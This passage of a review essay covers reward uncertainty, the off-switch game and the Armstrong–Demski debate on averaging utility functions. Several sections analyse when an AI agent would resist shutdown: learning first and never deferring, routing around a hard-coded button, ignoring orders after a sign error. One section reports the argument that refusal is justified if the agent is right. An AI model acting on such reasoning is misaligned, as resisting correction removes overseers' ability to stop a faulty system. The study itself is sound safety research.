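A robot can ask about what it is uncertain of instead of avoiding it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who writes a reward function for an assistant that books flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She forgets to penalise overnight flights, but the assistant still chooses the best flight in training because it happens to be a non-stop daytime one. The assistant can learn her preference about overnight flights by asking her to choose between two reward functions, one that leads to an $8 daytime flight and one that leads to a $6 overnight flight.

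The question is useful because neither of those flights is the best available. A finished reward function shows only which behaviour the designer likes best, but comparisons can reveal how they rank the others. In simulations, robots that asked such questions did substantially better in new environments than robots that learned from a finished reward function.

In another test by Mindermann and colleagues, the true reward depended on interactions between features. A learner that considered only linear rewards became fairly certain but chose badly in new environments.

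Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that questions about a map without lava can't reveal the weight of lava, so the designer has to consider other maps. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then combines them into one posterior. The robot plans with the posterior mean, so it relies on having enough evidence rather than on caution.

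In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes environments where the designer's answer would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward, and the designer revises the reward to work there. In a simplified driving task, the robot tended to propose situations where the current reward failed, and the car's behaviour in new environments improved faster. But the robot can propose only environments that its simulator contains. He and Dragan warn that it may still fail in unanticipated ways if later environments are drastically different.

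Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tested a risk-averse robot that asks questions about its reward function. The robot collects the maps it encounters into batches and asks a simulated human which of several reward functions works best on each map. When each batch introduced new features, the robot needed about 40 answers to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. Until then, the cautious robot's rewards were less variable but much lower than those of a robot that maximised expected reward. Two of the cautious rules kept it close to its starting position. The best compromise was to maximise the mean reward minus a small multiple of its variance.

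A robot doesn't have to resolve all its uncertainty about the reward. The questions in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* concentrated on a few high-impact state-action pairs, and there were no questions about most pairs. This nearly eliminated regret, though much of the uncertainty remained. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes a related method by Zhang and colleagues (2018), in which the agent may freely change some features of its environment and asks its supervisor about changing others.

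*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves that an agent that can defer to a human mentor probably won't cause an unprecedented event on its own if it is pessimistic enough. The probability that it asks the mentor for help also falls to zero over time, though the proof gives no limit on how long this takes.

### Learning caution from demonstrations

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) replaced the written reward with demonstrations. A person drove a simulated robot through part of a village, almost entirely on asphalt and never near mud. The robot considered 64 reward functions, each giving grass, mud and asphalt a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. The researchers then tested it on three journeys where it could encounter mud.

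| Method | Weight of grass | Weight of mud | Share of each journey spent in mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | −0.30 | 0 | 31%, 17%, 90% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | −0.26 | −0.69 | 21%, 0%, 0% |
| Bayesian, informed prior | −0.69 | −1.25 | 6%, 0%, 0% |

The standard method left mud at its initial weight of zero, so the robot preferred mud to the grass that the driver had avoided. The Bayesian robots avoided mud completely on two of the journeys, but one of those routes was over 60% longer.

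The risk-averse rule did not contribute to this apparent success. The rule gives a terrain the lowest possible weight if a measure of uncertainty reaches 0.99 out of 1. For mud, the measure was 0.98 with the uniform prior and 0.80 with the informed one, so both robots used the posterior mean. With the uniform prior, that mean was negative mainly because the allowed weights run from −2 to 1 and average −0.5. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule would have given both mud and grass a weight of −2 under the uniform prior, and the robot would not have distinguished terrain that the driver avoided from terrain that the driver never saw.

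## The off switch: whether uncertainty about reward keeps an agent deferential

Uncertainty about reward can make a robot cautious, and it can also give the robot a reason to let a person decide. Researchers have studied this most closely by asking whether a robot will let someone switch it off. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to prevent this, since, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an agent that is unsure of its goal would leave its off switch alone.

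### Why a robot would accept a veto

In their game, the robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The action has utility $U$ for the human, and the robot being off has utility 0. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know $U$.

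Suppose something blocks the way round the rug, so the robot with the coffee can only cross or switch off. If the coffee is worth 10 to the owner, crossing is worth $10-4-2w$, which is 6 if the owner doesn't mind about the rug ($w=0$) and −4 if they do ($w=5$). A robot that is 90% sure the owner doesn't mind expects 5 from crossing at once. If it waits, an owner who minds will switch it off and one who doesn't will let it cross, so waiting is worth $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$.

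The general result follows in a few lines. Let $U^+$ be the utility of the action when it is good and 0 otherwise, and let $U^-$ be the size of the loss when it is bad and 0 otherwise. A rational human lets only good actions through, so waiting is worth $E[U^+]$. Acting at once is worth $E[U^+]-E[U^-]$, and switching off is worth 0. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is therefore

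$$\Delta = \min\{E[U^-],\; E[U^+]\}.$$

The robot's expected gain from deferring to the human is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision works like free information, which can't make a rational agent worse off on average.

A broader set of candidates increases the gain only if $U$ is positive under some candidates and negative under others. A robot that considers only $w=0$ and $w=1$ values crossing at 6 or 4, so it gains nothing by waiting and is indifferent to its off switch. Replacing $w=5$ with $w=50$ raises the gain from 0.4 to 5.4, but increasing $w$ further adds nothing, because the robot would already switch itself off if it couldn't ask, and the most it can gain by asking is the value of crossing when crossing is harmless.

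### Erratic people and private information

The argument requires the human's choice to depend on $U$. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. A human may also choose badly, like the child in the self-driving car. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that is certain of $U$ has a reason to bypass the human unless the human is perfectly rational.

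Suppose the owner is noisily rational with $\beta = 0.5$. An owner who does not mind about the rug now switches the robot off by mistake 5% of the time, and one who minds lets it cross 12% of the time. The robot waits unless it is more than about 92.5% sure that the owner does not mind, so it still waits at 90% but crosses without asking at 95%. If the worse possibility is $w=50$ instead of $w=5$, the robot waits unless it is more than 99.7% sure. An unlikely candidate can therefore keep a robot deferential if the stakes under it are high.

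For a belief about $U$ that follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, $\pi'(U)$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because people are more likely to permit better actions, and the second is what it would lose if they overruled it at random. With a perfectly rational human and a mean of 5, the gain from waiting is almost zero when the standard deviation is 1, about 0.4 when it is 5 and 2.0 when it is 10. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the robot estimates utilities from what the human communicates. If the human is boundedly rational, the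 robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it also has to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who sells robots to customers with varying tastes. The robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened their incentive to wait but reduced the value they produced, and this reduction was larger when they had more actions to choose from.

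The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, an AI has to delete files for a person. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows which version its code was written for. Running the wrong code has a payoff of -5 if it crashes the older system and -1 if it fails on the newer one. If the AI always waits for permission, the average payoff is 1. If it runs code written for 1.0 without asking and waits only when the code was written for 2.0, the average is 1.75. So an AI that shares the goals of a perfectly rational person may still do better by sometimes acting without that person's permission. Garber and colleagues also showed that giving the person more information can make the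 AI defer less.

### Two candidates or ten

The Off-Switch Game assigns zero value to the AI being off, but people who switch off an AI go on pursuing their own goals. A capable agent would compare what those people would achieve without it to what it could achieve itself, and this comparison depends on how many candidate reward functions it considers.

Suppose each candidate reward function scores outcomes from 0 to 1. An agent that devotes all its resources to one candidate gets 1 under that candidate and 0 under the others. People are less capable but know what they want, so letting them take over yields 0.4 under whichever candidate is true. With two equally likely candidates, the agent can split its resources and get 0.5 under each, so it prefers splitting to deferring. With three, splitting yields only about 0.33 under each, so it prefers to defer. With ten, splitting yields only 0.1.

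The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the same reasoning with an AI that thinks people want one of three things: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI can now rule out blue paperclips, but it would have to guess between the other two. If a million possibilities remained instead of two, deferring would be the better choice even if people would achieve only a tiny fraction of what they want.

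The number of candidates is only a rough guide to whether the agent will defer, because the candidates also have to be hard to satisfy together. If returns diminish, so that a share $x$ of the resources yields $\sqrt{x}$, splitting them among six candidates yields 0.41 under each, which still beats deferring. The agent defers only once there are seven. Its belief also has to be spread fairly evenly across the candidates. With constant returns and no further evidence, an agent acting alone does best by backing the most probable candidate, and its expected return is that candidate's probability. An agent that gives one of ten candidates a probability of 0.9 therefore expects 0.9 from acting alone and won't defer.

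### Learning first and deferring never

This last point leads to the problem of *fully updated deference*, an objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Besides the two options compared above, splitting its resources or letting people switch it off, the agent can avoid shutdown, observe people until it knows which candidate is true, and then optimise that one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a version of this problem. In their game the human's decision is the only source of information about $U$, and they wrote that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from them and then decide.

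Adding more candidates does little to prevent this. Suppose the agent can identify the true candidate by asking yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the number of remaining candidates and lowers the reward by 0.01 through delay.

| Equally likely candidates | Split resources | Defer | Learn first, then optimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
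| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.4 | 0.80 |

The value of splitting falls in proportion to the number of candidates, but the loss from learning rises only with the logarithm of that number. In this example, the agent would need about $2^{60}$ candidates, or a billion billion, before deferring became the better option.

The agent can also start to resist being switched off before it has finished learning. If it can foresee that it will learn what it needs and then act on it, being switched off now would prevent that, so it has a reason to protect itself while it is still uncertain. It therefore treats its off switch much as an agent that had already finished learning would.

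Making the agent believe that it can't learn the true candidate by watching people probably wouldn't prevent this. The agent defers only because it expects people to do well under whichever candidate is true. If they do well by behaving differently under different candidates, the agent can learn from their behaviour. If they do reasonably well by behaving the same way under every candidate, then that behaviour is reasonably good under all of them, and a more capable agent can probably find something better.

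Uncertainty about reward also fails to keep an agent deferential if no evidence could resolve it. Once the agent expects to learn nothing more, it treats its posterior mean reward as one fixed utility function and has the same reasons to resist shutdown as any agent with a fixed goal. (Whether that average is safe to optimise hard is a separate dispute.) As Yudkowsky says in the exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain.

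### Whether the fault lies with uncertainty or with the prior

In the same exchange, Russell replied that the objection misunderstands the proposal. An agent can become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every better goal a probability of zero, for instance by allowing only the goals of making paperclips in one of three colours. Russell also treated "do nothing, keep observing" as another action in the Off-Switch Game. Unless the agent is sure that observing is harmless, it should announce that plan too and let the human veto it. If the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that would give people 99.9% of what they could have had, the result is probably still far better than anything they would manage unaided.

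Others who consider the objection weak suppose that the true utility function is among the candidates and that the agent refuses to shut down because it expects to do better than people would. If the agent is right, its refusal is good for people by their own standards. If it is wrong, it has made a mistake about the world, and a more capable agent should make fewer of those. They see the objection as a combination of two familiar problems, a bad prior and commercial pressure to build agents that act effectively even if their beliefs are poorly calibrated, neither of which is peculiar to uncertainty about utility. The figure of 0.4 for human control may also be too low, because people who switch off a faulty AI can build a better one.

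Critics reply that this concedes their main point. If deference ends once the agent has learned all it can, the designers must supply a prior and a learning rule that lead to the right utility function given unlimited data. Many researchers want an off switch because they don't expect to manage this. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports this doubt by showing that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour does not determine what that person wants. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) also points out that an agent may not be certain to learn people's actual preferences, and may not value learning at all. If the true utility function is missing from the ten candidates in the example, the agent still expects about 0.96 from learning first, but the outcome may be worth nothing to the people who wanted to stop it.

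Yudkowsky accepts that a correct learning rule is probably much simpler than a full description of human values. But nobody would need to switch off an AI with a correct rule, and an AI with a slightly wrong one would not let anyone correct it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct.

That leaves a more modest case for uncertainty. The limit may be far away, and until then an agent that asks questions and accepts correction is safer than one with a fixed goal. It might also learn early that people want to be able to switch it off, which is easier than learning everything else they care about.

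In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) stresses that an agent could learn a lot from a shutdown request itself. An urgent request is a credible sign that something terrible may happen, so it should make the agent take rare catastrophes more seriously. Suppose the agent thinks its plan is worth 6 but assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a candidate reward function under which the plan is worth −1,000. The plan has an expected value of about 5. If people are 100 times as likely to demand shutdown when the catastrophic candidate is true, their demand raises its probability to 9%, and the plan's expected value falls to about −86. Thorstad argues that anyone who still expects resistance must assume that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or cares little about them. This reply assumes that the designers included the catastrophic candidate in the prior.

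### A sign error in the candidates

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes several small games in which that kind of error disables the off switch (CIRL is the original name for assistance games). In one, the robot can choose a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth $2-52\theta$. The parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. Partway along the risky path, the human can order the robot to shut down, which is worth 0. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates the value of the risky path as $2+52\theta$.

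A robot with this error doesn't know $\theta$, but it thinks the risky path is worth either 2 or 54, and both values are better than the safe path or shutting down. It therefore takes the risky path whatever the human orders. If the human then tells it to shut down, it concludes that they have made one of the rare random mistakes its model allows for. The robot is uncertain about its reward, as the Off-Switch Game recommends, but both candidate values have the same sign, so the uncertainty gives it no reason to obey.

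In 5% of cases the robot has the error and $\theta$ is 1, which causes a loss of 50 and lowers the average result by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.45, so the human's average result is negative whatever they do. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe path, then order a shutdown if the robot ignores this. This yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

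The hard-coded button fails, however, if the robot can reach the same reward by a route on which nobody can press it. A faulty robot prefers that route because it knows the human might press the button. Carey considers two ways of paying the robot to keep the button within reach:

- *A large reward for shutting down.* The robot no longer avoids the button, but a working robot now shuts down too, so it never does anything useful.
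- *A reward equal to what the robot would have expected from carrying on.* This works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little. It fails if avoiding the button brings even a slight benefit, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

A broader set of candidates would have prevented this disaster. Suppose the robot assigned 1% probability to the formula with the correct sign and assumed that people choose at random 1% of the time. A shutdown order would raise the probability that the path is worth −50 from 0.5% to about 50%. The expected value of continuing would fall to about −11, so the robot would shut down. But the designers would have had to anticipate the error. Carey argues that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter to be safe in this way, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

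The robot can also be wrong about something other than the reward function. In Milli and colleagues' test, the robot obeys for a while and checks whether it can explain the orders. This test does not detect a robot that confuses two actions. Suppose the human always orders the better of the two, but the robot treats them as one action and always carries out the worse. It will predict every order, pass the test and then do the wrong thing indefinitely.

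Carey concludes that a shutdown button is for when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on the agent having a correct prior, reward function or list of actions. It should depend on one small module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The agent should have no incentive to remove or evade this module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much else in its design is wrong. Carey thinks such an agent is feasible within the assistance framework but does not present one. The games show that a single error can remove the incentive to obey, but not how likely such errors are, and Carey chose the payoffs so that one rare loss outweighs all the gains.

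Even without such errors, the conditions for a guarantee are demanding. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will shut down when a vigilant human would ask it to, provided that the agent can work out the human's values from what it observes, can shut itself down, and knows everything the human observes apart from those values, and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

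### One goal per move

A robot can also be impossible to correct because of how it interprets people, even if the true goal is among its candidates. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) demonstrate this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with a person and a robot who are building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner will add one more. The person wants either both new blocks at the side (shape A) or one at the side and one on top (shape B), but the robot doesn't know which.

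A standard robot interprets the person's move as if they were building alone. Someone who wants A has to place a block at the side. Someone who wants B can start with either block, so they place it at the side half the time. If the robot's prior probability for A is $b$, a block at the side raises it to at most

$$\frac{2b}{1+b},$$

however rational the robot assumes the person to be. If $b$ is below 1/3, this is less than one half. For instance, a prior of 0.25 rises only to 0.4. The robot then adds a block on top and completes B. If the person places their block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and also completes B. A person who wants A has no move that will get it.

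Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose instead a robot that assumes the person chose their move by considering how a standard robot would respond. Someone who wants B would then place a block on top, because a standard robot will reliably respond with one at the side. Only someone who wants A would place a block at the side. In the limit of a perfectly rational person, the robot becomes certain of the goal after one move, whatever its prior, as long as that prior gave both shapes a nonzero probability.

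This depends on people choosing their moves that way. Suppose the prior for A is 0.25 and correct, but the person acts as if they were building alone. The standard robot always completes B, so it is wrong 25% of the time. The new robot is never wrong about people who want A, but it misreads half of those who want B, so it is wrong 37.5% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot still gives people more control, since someone who knows how it interprets moves can always get the shape they want.

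The paper also uses "corrigible" more narrowly than people do in the debate about off switches. A robot is corrigible in this sense if the person can steer it to any goal on its list. The paper does not consider a robot that could gain by stopping the person from steering it.

The worked example and the experiments involve two goals. The theorem allows any number, but each goal needs at least one move that is best for that goal and no other, and making that move must not leave the person worse off. A person with two moves can therefore single out at most two goals in one round, and a robot with a thousand candidate goals would need a person with at least a thousand distinguishable moves. Computing the robot's strategy takes time only proportional to the number of goals, so the number of distinct moves is the tighter limit. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the case where several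 goals share a move, which would take more than one round to resolve.

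## Averaging over many imperfect utility functions: the dispute between Demski and Armstrong

Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski disagree about whether a very capable agent that has finished learning can safely maximise the average of its candidate utility functions. Their dispute is about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A *Goodhart effect* is the loss of true value that comes from optimising a proxy hard. Armstrong argues that averaging over a broad enough set of utility functions avoids most Goodhart effects. Demski replies that the average of many slightly wrong functions is also slightly wrong.

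### Valuable, necessary and disastrous variables

Armstrong's fullest statement of the case, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, starts with a concession. If the candidates leave out a variable that matters, averaging doesn't help. Armstrong therefore assumes that the designers have listed every variable that might matter, without knowing which ones do, and have sorted them into three classes:

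- *Valuable* variables add value roughly in proportion to their size.
- *Necessary* variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, make the valuable ones worthless if they go negative.
- *Disastrous* variables, such as a measure of suffering, do rapidly growing harm the further they fall below zero.

A candidate utility function is a guess $\sigma$ about which variables in each class really matter. It gives an outcome the utility

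$$U_\sigma = \Bigl(\sum_{v\in\sigma_1} v\Bigr)\prod_{v\in\sigma_2} H(v)\;-\;\sum_{v\in\sigma_3} e^{-v},$$

where $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ are the valuable, necessary and disastrous variables it picks, and $H(v)$ is 0 if $v$ is negative and 1 otherwise.

Suppose each class lists 100 variables and the agent knows that 10 in each class matter, but not which 10. Each variable then counts in a tenth of the candidates. As long as all the necessary variables are positive, an extra unit of a valuable variable adds 0.1 to the average. If one necessary variable goes negative, the agent loses 10% of the value that the valuable variables provide. A disastrous variable at −10 subtracts about 2,200 from the average. The agent will therefore trade valuable variables against each other freely, give up a necessary one only for a large gain, and almost never let a disastrous one fall far.

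A variable can appear in more than one class. For example, if happiness and misery lie on a single scale, the designers can list that variable as valuable and also as disastrous below some critical level.

Some mistakes do little harm in this scheme. If the designers think that 20 of the necessary variables matter when only 10 do, the agent expects to lose 20% instead of 10% when one goes negative. This makes it somewhat too careful, but it still protects all of them. Putting a variable in the wrong class is much worse. An agent that treats a necessary variable as merely valuable may trade it away and reduce the true utility to zero. If it treats a disastrous variable as valuable, it counts a fall to −10 as a loss of 10 units when the true loss is about 22,000.

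Even with a correct list, some errors in the weights can be harmful. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that want more of everything people want but make different trade-offs. For any achievable outcome in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another, some agent of this kind prefers that outcome to all others, even if people consider it terrible. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

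The loss from a wrong trade-off depends on what is feasible. Suppose people value $2a+b$ and the agent maximises $a+2b$. If $a+b$ can be at most 10, the agent achieves a true value of 10 out of a possible 20. If the limit is $a^2+b^2 \le 100$, it achieves 17.9 out of a possible 22.4. Armstrong's wrong count is a milder error because it rescales a whole class and leaves the trade-offs between valuable variables unchanged.

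### The one-half threshold

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a response to an earlier version of Armstrong's case, Demski asks how much it helps to have the true utility function among the candidates. Suppose it has a weight of 0.3 and all the functions score plans from 0 to 1. Plan X scores 0 on the true function and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.70. Plan Y scores 1 on the true function and 0.5 on the rest, for an average of 0.65. The agent chooses X, which is worthless under the true function, even though it gave that function a substantial probability and could have chosen Y, which is perfect.

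A weight of 0.3 doesn't reserve 30% of the resources for the true function. It only sets the rate at which the agent trades that function off against the others. Demski concludes that the true function needs a weight above one half to be sure of any consideration. If its weight is $p$ and some plan scores 1 on it, that plan's average is at least $p$. A plan that scores $x$ on the true function can average at most $px+(1-p)$, so the agent will choose it only if

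$$x \ge \frac{2p-1}{p}.$$

If the true function has a weight of 0.6, this guarantees it a score of only 1/3. At a weight of 0.9 the guaranteed score is 0.89, and below one half there is no guarantee. Spreading belief over more candidates usually lowers the weight of each, so a true function in a broad space will rarely reach that threshold.

This is a worst case. Demski points out that plausible candidates should agree about a lot, since they all have to fit the same evidence. But uncertainty doesn't by itself lead the agent to choose plans that satisfy every candidate. In the discussion below the essay, Demski imagines an AI with even odds between wanting paperclips and wanting staples. It could make objects that serve as both, but if each one takes more than twice the material of a paperclip or a staple, the AI gets a higher average utility by making only paperclips or only staples. It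 then has a 50% chance of producing nothing of value.

### When the gamble is acceptable

Armstrong defends a similar gamble in *When Goodharting Is Optimal*. A robot can stand on a left or a right square, and is 50.1% sure that only turns spent on the left one count. It goes left and stays there forever. Alternating would waste turns in the middle, though staying left looks unfair to the possibility that the right square is the one that counts. Even someone who wanted the robot on the right would prefer that it pick one side and stay, if they didn't yet know which side it would consider more likely.

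Armstrong thinks such gambles alarm us because we know things about our values that the example leaves out. One is that returns diminish. If the $n$th turn on a square is worth $1/(\log n + 1)$, the best policy keeps returning to both squares, whatever the odds. Another is that compromises can be efficient. If a third square is worth 0.7 under the more likely function and 0.5 under the other, the robot goes there, because the average is 0.60 and staying on the left square yields only 0.501.

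Armstrong gave the same kind of answer to the one-half threshold, which assumes the true function is roughly linear in resources. If losing some key variable is a very steep loss, the true function might give plan X a large negative score instead of 0, and Y would win if that score were below about −0.17. Even if every function must stay between 0 and 1, steep losses help, because most plans that preserve the key variable then score near the top. A compromise that scored 0.9 on the true function and 0.7 on the rest would average 0.76 and beat X.

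Armstrong concludes that designers need not unduly fear Goodhart effects under four conditions:

1. The agent averages its candidates instead of acting on the most probable one.
2. The ideal function is among them and has no unusual penalty on its probability.
3. The designers have put all the functions on a comparable scale.
4. If returns diminish, the functions say so explicitly.

The third condition matters more in a broad space because some of the many candidates will be unusually easy to satisfy. Without a common scale, the agent will put most of its effort into those. Armstrong considers the second condition the hardest to meet, because our ideal function is probably complicated and learning methods tend to favour simple ones. Demski agrees that extra information of this kind reduces Goodhart effects but is not convinced that it removes them.

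### Whether averaging cancels the errors

Much depends on what "slightly wrong" means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if the average differs from the true function by at most $\varepsilon$ for every available policy, the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$ by maximising it. This is because the average can be at most $\varepsilon$ too high for the chosen policy and $\varepsilon$ too low for the best one. Accuracy on every tested case doesn't guarantee this bound, because the agent may choose an untested policy.

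Cross and colleagues show that a small error in a utility function can lead to disaster. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People give these settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. If a utility function matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1, it is wrong about only one setting, but an agent that maximises it will crash the trains. For continuous worlds, Cross and colleagues prove that functions this bad exist however rare and small the permitted disagreements with people's values are. They stress that the result does not show how likely training is to produce such a function.

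Averaging can remove an error like this. If only one of ten equally likely candidates gives the crash a value of 1 and the others give it 0, its average is 0.1, far below the 0.9 for the best setting. But a larger search can find settings where many candidates are wrong at once. If each of the ten has an independent 10% chance of giving any particular bad setting a value of 1, all ten will do so for about one bad setting in ten billion. With two switches, this is almost impossible. With 40 switches there are about a trillion settings, so if nearly all are bad, about 110 of them will have a higher average than the best one. With 100 independent candidates, we wouldn't expect a bad setting to beat the best one until there were about 260 switches.

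Breadth therefore makes the average more robust to optimisation, but only up to a point. This is close to Demski's view that averaging may make a quantitative difference but not a qualitative one. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, which makes averaging look more effective than it is likely to be in practice. A value learner's candidates come from the same designers and fit the same data, so they are likely to share errors that averaging cannot remove.

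Demski expects the candidate utility functions to agree about plans similar to those people have given feedback on, and to disagree about unusual ones. There are many more unusual plans, so one of them probably has the highest average utility. A commenter replied that the agent should ask its overseer when the candidates disagree. Demski accepted this for moderately capable systems but noted that eventually the answer isn't valuable enough to justify asking.

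Even perfect averaging works only with the right beliefs. *AISC team report*, by participants in the 2023 AI Safety Camp, looks at why the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint, which is that its estimate is often high because of an error in its favor. An agent with ideal beliefs anticipates this and discounts each estimate by the right amount, but an agent with wrong beliefs about the errors does not.

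For example, suppose the true values of plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A familiar plan looks worth 2, with a standard error of 0.5, and an unusual one looks worth 5, with a standard error of 3. Correct discounting lowers these estimates to 1.6 for the familiar plan and 0.5 for the unusual one, so the agent should choose the familiar plan. If the agent assumes a standard error of 1 for both, it calculates 1.0 and 2.5 and chooses the unusual plan. The team calls this a second-level Goodhart's law because the agent optimises a proxy for its ideal beliefs.

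Experience can correct some of these mistakes. If options that the agent scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, it can learn to lower such scores. But Demski notes that ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee this correction if the truth is outside the hypothesis space, and no method can learn it for extreme values that the agent has hardly ever encountered.

### Average or minimum

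A designer who distrusts the average could have the agent maximise its worst score under any candidate, like the cautious robot in Lavaland. Armstrong thinks this is usually a mistake. The two rules treat disastrous variables similarly, since both penalise a large fall exponentially, but they can differ enormously on necessary variables. Suppose the list has a trillion trillion possibly necessary variables and only one of them matters. If any variable on the list goes negative, the outcome is worthless under some candidate, so the worst-case agent treats it as worthless, while the average falls by one part in a trillion trillion.

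The worst-case agent behaves even more strangely if one listed variable is already negative. Its score then doesn't depend on any of the valuable variables, so it will give up almost everything they provide for a tiny chance of making the negative variable positive.

Armstrong also argues more generally that anyone who prefers the minimum must have a reason to expect the average to go wrong. That reason is information about what could happen and how bad it would be, so the designers can build it into the average. Armstrong admits this is not fully proven. Designers may also be worse at modelling their own uncertainty than they think, in which case a crude minimum could be safer in practice.

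A commenter objected that the argument fails against an opponent. Suppose a vehicle can take either of two roads and an enemy has one landmine. If the mine is equally likely to be on either road, both roads are equally good on average. But if the driver always breaks the tie by going left, an enemy who knows this will mine the left road. If the driver tosses a coin, the vehicle meets the mine half the time whatever the enemy does. Game theory finds this policy by assuming the worst possible placement of the mine, which resembles taking a minimum.

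Demski also thinks resisting an adversary seems to require randomness, and mentions the *quantiliser*, an agent that picks at random from the best few per cent of a set of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. Demski warns that an adversary may also come from the agent's own search, since a rich enough hypothesis space may contain hypotheses that are themselves optimisers.

Demski also mentions the option of raising each candidate's score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. The three rules compare plans X and Y as follows.

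| Rule | Plan X | Plan Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.70 | 0.65 | X |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.50 | Y |
| Weighted product | 0 | 0.62 | Y |

An agent that maximizes the product never reduces one candidate's score to zero for the sake of the others. But this applies even to a candidate with a weight of one in a million, so a single absurd hypothesis can rule out a plan by giving it a score of exactly zero. A score of 0.01 from the same candidate would make almost no difference. As in Lavaland, a lot depends on where the designer puts the zero point.

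### Whether there is a true utility function to include

Demski also questioned whether any "true" utility function captures our preferences and, if one does, whether it would be in the space. Without one, it isn't clear how to measure the agent's performance. Armstrong replied that one can define the right utility function as the output of a procedure that starts from people's preferences and some normative assumptions. The function is then in the space by definition, provided the space is large enough to contain the procedure's output. Demski still preferred methods that don't require the space to contain a true utility function, partly because they need fewer hypotheses and partly because people don't exactly have utility functions.

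*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives a philosophical reason for the same doubt. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function ranks all outcomes on one scale, so if Berlin was right, no consistent utility function represents human values completely. A content moderator balancing free expression against users' safety would then be looking for a correct weighting that does not exist. An agent can keep several objectives separate for a while, but it needs some way to choose between them when it acts. Spizzirri adds that modelling people as having a utility function is itself a normative commitment, and therefore counts assistance games among the methods with this problem.

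If this is correct, adding candidates can't solve the problem, because none of them is right. Averaging would still produce a definite compromise, but its weights would reflect the designers' prior rather than a fact about what people value. Spizzirri objects mainly to fixed specifications, so the objection is weaker against an agent that keeps revising its candidates in response to people.

The worry about proxies needs much weaker assumptions. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth shows that maximising a proxy misses the best outcome if the best achievable states keep at least one feature that the proxy omits above its minimum. The result assumes only that some states are best, not that anyone can rank the others. Concluding that the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now also requires comparing the present state with states where such a feature is at its minimum, which even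 an incomplete ranking may allow. Neth adds that using several proxies doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may all omit the same hard-to-measure features.

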